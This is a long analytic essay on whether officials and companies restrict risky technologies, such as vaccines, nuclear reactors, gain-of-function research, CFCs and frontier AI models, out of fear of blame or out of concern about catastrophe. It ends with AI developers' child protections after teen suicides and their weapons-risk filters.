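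Several governments later decided that the vaccine was a poor choice for younger people. Germany limited it mainly to people aged 60 and over from the end of March. Of the 28 countries studied in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022), 12 introduced age limits. Such limits could be sensible where infections were low. In April the Winton Centre at Cambridge University estimated that, in those conditions, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 cases of serious clotting. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 and 0.2.

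This is a better argument for an age limit than for stopping every injection. Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and health expert in Germany's junior governing party, said in Stol.it's *Viel mehr Tote durch Aussetzung der Impfung als durch Impfung selbst* that he would have decided differently. The regulator's advice was only a recommendation, and he thought a third wave of infections, the rarity of the complications and the damage to the vaccine's image all weighed against a pause.

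Officials answered that continuing to use the vaccine would have damaged public confidence more than pausing it. Health minister Jens Spahn presented the pause as a way to preserve trust in the vaccine. When Chancellor Angela Merkel later announced the age limit, she similarly said in the Bundesregierung's *Decision of Ministers of Health* that trust comes from knowing that somebody will follow up every suspicion.

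### Whether the pause protected confidence

Confidence was already falling in some places. A vaccination centre in Perugia had planned to give 2,600 AstraZeneca injections on 15 March, but only 66 people came, according to Fortune (2021). Some may have stayed away because they weren't sure the vaccine was still available.

Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. After adjusting for earlier trends and vaccine supplies, they found that the share of adults with at least one dose of any COVID-19 vaccine after the pauses was half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused. The difference was not statistically significant, but their figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. It could also have missed one because people in the other nine countries had heard the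 news too, and because a country with scarce doses can use all of them even if many people have become unwilling to be vaccinated.

Surveys can detect that unwillingness directly. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found that the share of people in the EU who said they were unlikely to accept a vaccine rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions. The rise was mostly short-lived and concentrated among people with little trust in science. People may have been reacting to the clots as much as to the pause, since both were in the news that week. One earlier study summarised in the paper compared countries that suspended the vaccine with countries that did not and found a modest increase in hesitancy. Another found that people also reacted to suspensions abroad.

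Business Recorder's *Political role under fire in European AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions* reported a German poll in which 54% supported the pause and 39% thought it excessive. The share willing to be vaccinated had fallen by two percentage points in two weeks, to 71%.

Critics who predicted a lasting collapse in vaccination were therefore probably wrong, but none of these studies shows that pausing protected confidence. If it had, we would expect people in countries that kept using the vaccine to have become more reluctant to get vaccinated than people in countries that paused.

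### A verdict on each test

**Strictness and expected harm.** The pause was too broad because governments also stopped vaccinating older people, who had the most to gain, even though all seven German patients were about 50 or younger. Since the pause lasted only a few days, this was a small error by the standards of drug regulation, and one that an honest regulator in a hurry could have made.

**Different exposure to blame.** Italy gives the clearest result. Its medicines agency did not change its mind about the vaccine between 14 and 15 March, but continuing to use it became much riskier for ministers once Germany had stopped. Magrini's explanation makes it unlikely that Italy paused mainly because of what ministers learned from the German cases, though that may have played a part. In Germany, the evidence and the exposure to blame changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.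 In Jain and Lorgelly's data, the countries that paused were on average more democratic, and voters there can punish ministers more easily. This is only weak evidence of blame avoidance, because those countries were also richer and may have had better monitoring of side effects.

**Visibility.** Italy first banned one batch after widely reported deaths, though its own agency did not attribute them to the vaccine. We would expect this if visible harm mattered more than evidence. But in Germany, the cases that frightened the public were also good evidence of danger.

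The Italian investigations gave vaccinators reason to fear liability, but there is no direct evidence that the investigations influenced the national suspension. The German government denied any such influence, and nobody has produced evidence to contradict the denial.

Governments said they would wait for the EMA and restarted vaccinations soon after it reported. Either honest uncertainty or fear of blame could explain this, since after 18 March a minister could say that the EMA had approved the decision. The German age limit is better evidence of good faith, because the government tightened the rules again when more cases appeared among younger people.

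The test for disasters that have never happened does not apply, because the pandemic was already killing thousands of people a day.

Fear of blame is thus the best explanation for Italy's decision and probably an important part of France's. Germany's is harder to judge. Spahn had a recommendation from his regulator, but he also faced a general election in six months, and he would have been an obvious person to blame if another young person had died after he ignored the advice. When he paused vaccinations, opposition leaders demanded his dismissal anyway. PTA in Love's *Nutzen überwiegt Risiken* reported him saying on 18 March that continuing to vaccinate would have been hard to *verantworten*, a German verb that can mean either to justify something or to take responsibility for it.

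## Look for limits on disasters that have not happened

When ministers suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, they could already be blamed for deaths. Limits on a technology that has not yet hurt anybody are a better test of motive. Regulators and companies that fear blame would impose few limits before the first disaster, while those concerned about catastrophe would impose them wherever the expected harm is large enough to justify them.

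The most informative limits are those that came before any disaster and that few voters were demanding. Voters can dread something that has never happened and punish whoever permits it, so an early limit alone does not prove that officials were worried about catastrophe. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people often overreact to frightening but very unlikely dangers.

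### Why officials neglect rare catastrophes

The law professor Jonathan Wiener has given the best-known account of why we should expect few limits aimed at disasters that have not happened. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishing ground, each take too much of it. Societies can learn from experience to cooperate over a commons, since fishermen see their catches shrink, but societies cannot learn that way about a disaster that comes once in a thousand years, or only once. Wiener names three causes of the neglect of such disasters.

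He calls the first the *unavailability heuristic*. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and there are no examples of a disaster that has never happened. People can also fail to take familiar disasters seriously. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, reports that homeowners in flood-prone areas often avoid buying insurance and that building owners give earthquake precautions less weight than engineers do. The public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. If he is right, officials who want to prevent an unprecedented disaster will hear from a few scientists but hardly any voters.

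*Mass numbing* means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to a charity for hungry children. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A minister who prevents a disaster should therefore not expect gratitude in proportion to the number of lives saved.

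The third cause, *underdeterrence*, is the weak threat of punishment already included in the model of the blame-fearing official. Only this cause concerns blame. The other two would lead to neglect even if officials never worried about their careers. So would the free-rider problem, which Phillips-Robins (2022) adds to the list in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Whoever pays to prevent a pandemic gets only part of the benefit, so everyone has a reason to leave it to others. Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessment by a US regulator that tried to put a value on reducing the risk of pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. He also notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

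Inaction before a disaster is therefore poor evidence of blame avoidance, because too many other things predict it.

Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early against a catastrophe is that we cannot learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. A regulator who is uncertain about a new painkiller can allow it, watch what happens and change course. But Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase another risk, as happened with nuclear power.

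### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians would have more reason to prevent disasters if voters rewarded them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether voters do by comparing federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in about 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It looks at changes within each county, so lasting differences between places like Florida and Vermont could not produce the result.

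Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on its vote share. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

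This choice was costly if Healy and Malhotra are right that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. They found that 1% more spending on preparedness over two presidential terms went with 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the reduction was worth about $49 million. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 saved per dollar within a single term. Levees and plans last longer than that. If they lose 6% of their value a year and future savings are discounted at 4% a year, the total comes to about $15.

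The margin of error on the 0.105% means that this widely quoted figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27 for every dollar spent. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project on the list would probably be worth less. Still, even a return of $3 would be a good reason to spend more.

The details suggest that voters may have preferred cheques to public works, whatever the works were for, rather than simply being short-sighted. They did not reward preparedness projects, even when the same president started and finished them. They rewarded relief only when the money went directly to individuals, and grants for clearing debris and other shared benefits won no votes. The data include too few preparedness payments to individuals to tell whether voters would have rewarded those.

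Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra in interviews that the agency had moved towards relief partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew concentrated on its failure to help victims afterwards. This is only the recollection of a few people, but it is what we would expect if blame influenced the budget.

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) show that voters can behave this way without being foolish. In their mathematical model, voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that the incumbent spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect him and would punish him if he spent more. For example, a mayor might propose an enormous sea wall. The town might need it, or the mayor might want to enrich friends in the concrete business. Voters cannot tell which, so a mayor who wants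 to look honest has a reason not to build it.

Survey results are more hopeful. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the government does. Telling people that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the average share for preparedness by about five percentage points. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, which suggests that experience may not teach voters to prepare. More than 30% of respondents were opposed or indifferent to a local dam that would cost $2 million and save about $20 million.

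Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that Americans prefer prevention to relief. In their national surveys, most people supported spending more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes, and many mentioned prevention unprompted. The samples were not random, and respondents could support prevention without having to pay for it. But ballot measures on disaster prevention, where voters decide on actual spending, passed as often as other ballot measures.

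Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely notice it. Reporters film helicopters delivering food but seldom film a culvert that prevented a flood. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. An official who believes this has little reason to act early, even if the public would be grateful.

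Evidence from floods and hurricanes only partly applies to technologies, however. Those disasters recur, so voters know roughly what prevention spending is for. A government can also announce a ban on a technology in a way that people notice. The history of particular technologies is better evidence of whether officials act in advance.

### Nuclear power

American officials considered reactor disasters before any commercial reactor had suffered one. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that the worst plausible accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. In the same year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total payable after an accident at $560 million, about a twelfth of that damage. Limiting the industry's liability was one of legislators' first responses to the risk of a nuclear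 disaster, because companies would not build reactors otherwise.

Regulators came to expect every large power reactor to have a containment building, a thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material if everything else failed. This was expensive protection against a kind of accident that had not yet happened at a commercial plant, so it is a good example of caution driven by the fear of catastrophe. It probably helped that people already had an image of nuclear disaster from Hiroshima. In 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The containment held, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby.

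#### The rise in cost

Reactors became cheaper at first, as new technologies usually do. AI Impacts reports that the cost per kilowatt fell by a roughly constant fraction with each doubling of total nuclear capacity until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to push costs up. The Three Mile Island accident came nine years later, so it cannot have started the rise. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to take environmental reviews much more seriously, and the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept adding requirements. After the accident, the NRC required changes to plants that were already half built, while the owners paid interest on their loans.

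Safety oversight has probably raised the cost of building American nuclear plants by less than the tenfold increase AI Impacts attributes to it. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation's share is hard to separate out, since some supervisors are there because a rule requires them or because a late rule change means doing work twice.

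The rules may also have kept costs high indirectly, because companies that build few reactors get little practice and try out fewer designs. AI Impacts argues that the restrictions of the 1970s slowed learning about safety as well as cost.

#### Radiation too weak to notice

Much of the argument about over-regulation concerns small doses of radiation. US rules assume that the risk of cancer rises in a straight line with the dose, with no safe threshold. A common estimate is that one sievert, a very large dose, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If a million people each receive an extra ten-thousandth of a sievert, this assumption implies five deaths. The average American gets about thirty times that dose every year from natural sources, so nobody could detect the five extra deaths among the ordinary cancer deaths.

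The NRC also expects plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. Critics complain that this gives engineers no clear point at which to stop reducing doses. The AI Impacts article reports an impression that most scientists reject the NRC's model of radiation risk. But the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2006 and judged it consistent with risk rising in proportion to dose, as the model assumes, and the effects of very small doses are too slight to measure reliably. Genuine uncertainty about those effects can explain much of this strictness.

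Fear of visible harm does not explain the radiation rule well, because an official who worried only about identifiable victims would have no reason to guard against five untraceable cancers in a million people. But the rule does protect officials, because relaxing it would mean telling the public that some extra radiation is acceptable.

#### Coal

When a country closes a reactor or decides not to build one, it has to replace the electricity, and for decades that often meant burning coal. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from coal killed about 25 people in Europe for every terawatt-hour of electricity. Their figure for nuclear power was below 0.1. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal plants of that kind would kill about 200 people a year. Modern coal plants with good filters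 kill fewer people, but still far more than reactors do in a normal year.

Nuclear power would be deadlier than coal only if nuclear accidents were very bad and fairly frequent. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, and the World Health Organization expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. Some estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher. By the same European average, burning coal in place of a single reactor for twenty years would also kill about 4,000 people.

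Germany is a clear case of a government responding to an accident that revealed little about its own reactors. In 2010 Chancellor Merkel's government extended their working lives by an average of twelve years. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, and less than two weeks before an important state election, her government ordered the seven oldest German reactors to shut down. In May, Germany's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been, but parliament voted that summer to close all the German plants.

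Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mostly because coal plants ran more. Nobody can identify the people who died from the extra pollution, but if a German reactor had melted down a year after Merkel extended its life, everybody could have blamed her.

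Fear of blame explains the timing of the policy better than the policy as a whole. It predicts that rules will relax as attention fades, but Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, during an energy crisis. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already legislated to phase it out. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. In both countries, public demand probably mattered at least as much as fear of blame.

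#### The American reforms

American politicians have recently begun to blame the regulator for refusing. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and became law in July 2024, cut fees for companies developing new reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the commission of protecting Americans from the most remote risks with too little regard for the cost. The order set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the straight-line model, and gave it until November 2026 to finish revising its rules. In January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own directives, which apply to its laboratories and some experimental reactors.

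Between 2023 and 2026, demand for electricity rose, partly because of data centres, and more powerful people became annoyed about delays, while radiation remained as dangerous as before. Drug companies and AIDS campaigners put similar pressure on the FDA in the early 1990s. But a regulator that counted deaths from coal would also have wanted to approve reactors faster, so the reforms could be a correction as well as a response to pressure. It would be easier to believe that safety guided the reforms if the order had asked for the best estimate of radiation risk without making clear which answer the president wanted.

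### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the group thought the results might be dangerous. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued rules in 1976. The NIH loosened them in stages over the next few years as experiments and experience proved reassuring.

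This is how someone sincerely worried about a catastrophe ought to behave. But blame was also a concern at Asilomar. Lawyers warned the scientists that injured laboratory workers might sue, and many of them feared that politicians would write stricter rules if scientists did not write their own.

#### From the ferret experiments to the pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. People have caught H5N1 from birds and often died of it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. The teams wanted to learn which mutations would let it do so. Their work was an example of *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities.

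Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. The US government began reviewing some of these experiments before funding them, but it kept paying for the work until October 2014. The White House then paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause initially affected around twenty projects, and the NIH later let some continue.

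When the White House announced the pause on gain-of-function experiments in October 2014, it cited three incidents that came to light that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Someone had also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, and the experiments were no more dangerous than they had been in 2012.

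The accidents weakened the case for the experiments, even though a sudden restriction after embarrassing but unrelated accidents looks like blame avoidance. Much of that case rested on the claim that the best laboratories hardly ever make mistakes, and some of the best laboratories in the country had just made several.

Scientists disagreed enormously about the risk. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used past rates of laboratory infection to estimate how often one would start an uncontrollable outbreak. They estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, which implied between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had far better protection than the ones in their data, and calculated that a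 pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. When experts disagree this much, it is reasonable to stop and commission a proper assessment, whatever the motive.

Even the lowest risk in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is ten times the risk in the hypothetical virus experiment, which an official who feared blame would have approved. From 2011 to 2014, American officials mostly approved real experiments of this kind.

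#### The rules that followed

The government replaced the pause with a review system in December 2017, when the accidents of 2014 had been out of the news for three years. The NIH now referred a proposal to a panel at its parent department if it expected the work to make a *potential pandemic pathogen*, one that could spread widely and kill many people, more dangerous. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. The NIH decided what to refer even though it wanted to fund the research, and the department at first kept the panel's members and reasoning secret. The strong initial response and the weak system that followed fit well with the idea that officials were trying to avoid blame.

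After COVID-19 emerged, many voters came to believe that it began in a laboratory in Wuhan, where the NIH had helped to pay for coronavirus research. Intelligence agencies and scientists still disagree about whether it began there or with an animal. In May 2024 the White House published a new policy that covered more pathogens and gave universities more duties. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

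The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and paused it elsewhere until the replacement policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal grants for up to five years. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed its September deadline for the policy and still had not published it at the end of 2025, so the pause continued.

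In his order, Trump cites widespread death, a catastrophic risk, as a reason for acting, and he also blames the Biden administration by name for allowing the research. These limits, the strictest so far, came after a pandemic that many people already blamed on laboratories. Concern about catastrophe explains what the rules target, but blame better explains why they became strict when they did.

An older outbreak suggests that restrictions depend heavily on whether people can trace the harm. In 1977 a strain of influenza returned almost unchanged after an absence of about twenty years. A virus circulating among people would have changed more in that time, so many scientists think it came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial. It may have killed several hundred thousand people. Few members of the public heard about its probable origin, no official lost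 a job over it, and governments adopted nothing like the limits of 2014 or 2025.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the chemicals were stable, did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer.

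The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Nobody could identify victims then or later, because doctors cannot trace a particular skin tumour to spray cans. Fear of blame gives officials very little reason to act in such a case.

The ban was also cheap, because manufacturers could replace CFCs in sprays with other gases or a simple pump, often for less money. Many customers had already switched. Governments did much less about refrigerators and foam, for which nobody had a ready substitute. By the mid-1980s, those uses had brought world CFC production back to roughly its 1974 level.

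In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They acted before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions, though it surely affected the mood outside the negotiations. Once the evidence was firm, governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, as we would expect if they were responding to the size of the danger.

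*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports US government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost them $21 billion. Most of the benefit would come from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone, so it did not face a free-rider problem.

qbolec's commenters on LessWrong were right that manufacturers had substitutes to sell, but the substitutes for refrigerators did not come first. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. In 1986 it said that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. So the prospect of limits helped to produce the substitutes, and the prospect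 of substitutes then made companies readier to accept limits. DuPont also stood to gain from selling patented replacements, as suspicious European competitors pointed out. CFCs were only about 2% of its revenue.

Ozone is the best of these cases for the view that governments can act on deaths nobody will ever see, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. By 1987 many scientists thought serious damage was likely if production kept growing, so governments did not have to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. The precaution also cost so little that taking it did not require much concern, which makes it weaker evidence of a strong motive than an expensive precaution would be.

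### Geoengineering and the problem of choosing cases

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, such as by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has deployed it on a large scale, and small groups of campaigners have stopped even modest experiments. The usual objection is that nobody has shown it to be safe. AI Impacts observes that this is partly because people keep preventing the research.

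People held back from geoengineering even though it had never caused a disaster. Officials' fear of blame probably doesn't explain this, because for a long time hardly any official had to make a decision about it. Climate scientists discouraged one another from working on the subject, and after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Moral objection to tampering with the climate fits this pattern better, together with a reasonable fear of side effects and a worry that governments would use the technology as an excuse to keep burning coal. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has used the technology yet, since it works within months or years and the worst of global warming is still to come.

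AI Impacts concludes from this case, along with nuclear power and human challenge trials, that regulators can hold back technologies worth billions or even trillions of dollars, partly because they are blamed for failures and get little credit for successes. It offers this as a plausible explanation and gives no measurements. Medical regulators do face this imbalance, but it explains little of the difference between countries. French officials would have had as much to fear from a meltdown as American ones, yet France built reactors until they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity.

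One difference is that the French state owned the electricity company, so after the 1973 oil crisis ministers could expect blame for power shortages as well as for accidents. An official who is responsible only for safety can be blamed for an accident but gains nothing from a reactor that works. AI Impacts discusses this asymmetry under the heading of separating safety decisions from the gains of deployment, and that separation may matter more than anything peculiar to regulators. If the same official is also responsible for the electricity supply, fear of blame starts to favour building the reactor.

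AI Impacts looked for valuable technologies that people had been slow to pursue, so it was bound to find restraint. Three such cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but they cannot show how common it is. It also isn't clear, according to the article, who would have profited from these technologies. If no company or government could have captured much of the value, perhaps nobody was seriously tempted to pursue them.

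The ozone case has the same weakness. People cite it as a precedent because it went well, so studying it alone would make governments seem better at acting in advance than they are. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed CFCs for refrigerators, had earlier put lead into petrol. In 1924 lead fumes killed several workers who were making the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public too. That harm had not yet appeared, and after an inquiry the US government let sales continue. It did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

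Looking only for disasters that have not happened biases the sample further toward cases where officials acted early, because when they neglect a danger and it kills people, the case counts instead as regulation after a disaster. A fairer study would start with warnings that experts gave before anyone knew the outcome, then count how often governments acted on them and what that cost. It would include false alarms, where acting early would have wasted money, and the AI laws that legislators have passed before any disaster. Until someone does such a study, cases like containment buildings, the Asilomar rules and the ban on CFC sprays show that officials and scientists sometimes act before there is anyone to blame, but not how often they do.

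## Apply the tests to companies, above all AI developers

Companies can restrict their own technologies before any government acts, but their incentives differ from a regulator's. The FDA earns nothing when a good drug sells, while the manufacturer may earn billions. A company that holds a product back therefore loses sales immediately, and a rival may take its customers.

Harm costs companies money too. Victims can sue, customers can leave, investors can sell their shares and staff can resign. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi explains that lawsuits can penalise companies whose products are less safe than they should be. This pushes companies to improve safety until further improvements would cost more than they are worth.

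Such penalties work much less well for catastrophes because of the ceiling on damages that Weil described. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $2 billion by releasing an AI model that has a 1% chance of killing a million people. If we value a life at $10 million, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so the release makes money on average.

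### What companies learn not to write down

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, and this was the largest such award in a personal injury case. Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), attributes the award partly to the company's comparison of the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

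The best-known document in the litigation over GM's fuel tanks was a 1973 memo by a GM engineer. He assumed that fuel fires killed up to 500 people a year in GM cars, valued each life at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road. By that calculation, preventing every death was worth about $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the punitive damages against GM to about $1.1 billion.

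Viscusi tested how people react to such calculations by giving almost 500 citizens eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically compared risk and cost, even when its analysis was sound. Awards also rose if the company had used the higher value of life that government agencies use, although a company that values lives more highly should spend more on saving them. Viscusi attributes this to jurors treating the company's figure as a starting point, so that a larger figure leads to a larger award.

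In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun recalls the outrage over a partly mistaken story, that Ford had decided against an $11 safety change to its Pinto despite expecting deaths. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford's notorious calculation covered fires after rollovers in American cars generally, and that Ford had written it for the regulator. But the mistaken version still illustrates how such a document looks to the public.

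The experiment's results warrant caution. The participants answered questions about a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert had already criticised earlier work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie for drawing strong conclusions about juries from this kind of evidence. While fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill, Exxon helped to fund research on punitive damages by Viscusi and several colleagues. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because Exxon had helped to fund it. A later experiment by Viscusi, reported in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented.

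Jurors may also have a defensible reason for their anger. A company that has calculated how many people will die knows about the danger, and we usually blame people more for harm they foresaw.

Whether or not jurors are right, the obvious lesson for a company's lawyers is to keep the price of a life out of its files. Managers can still weigh deaths against profits in their heads, but nobody can check their reasoning afterwards. A memo comparing the cost of a delay with the number of lives it would save would be excellent evidence of motive, but companies have good reason not to write one.

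Developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, do write a lot about danger. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce safety cases before continuing certain kinds of training. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those aviation and nuclear companies use. It need not mention profit or put a price on anyone's life, so it can avoid the comparison that angered Viscusi's participants. It could still look terrible in court if the argument turned out to be wrong.

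### Protections for minors

Some of the clearest restrictions on chatbots followed the suicides of teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October, and it announced new protections at about the same time. A year later, after more lawsuits, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons.

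The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later.

Neither company made these changes before the deaths became public. They may have learned something from the lawsuits, but OpenAI already had the conversations on its servers. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Even so, the lawsuit probably changed the blame OpenAI faced more than the information available to it.

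Character.AI gave up more than OpenAI, since about a tenth of its users were minors. OpenAI's parental controls were optional and required it to give up little. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and would now relax some limits for adults because it had better tools for handling the problem. This could be a sensible response to better tools, but we would also expect it if the company had tightened its rules only while the public was watching.

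Character.AI went ahead with its ban although competitors still let teenagers chat with their bots. Either principle or fear of blame could explain this. A grieving family sues the company whose chatbot their child used, so each company can reduce its own liability whatever its rivals do. But a company trying to prevent a catastrophe may achieve nothing by holding back if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. So a company's willingness to act alone is poor evidence of its motive unless we also know what it would have been liable for.

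### Limits on harm that had not happened

Anthropic added filters to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The company said it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nobody had carried out an attack with such weapons using Claude's help.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because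 it is judging its own product and reaching a higher threshold means more expensive precautions.

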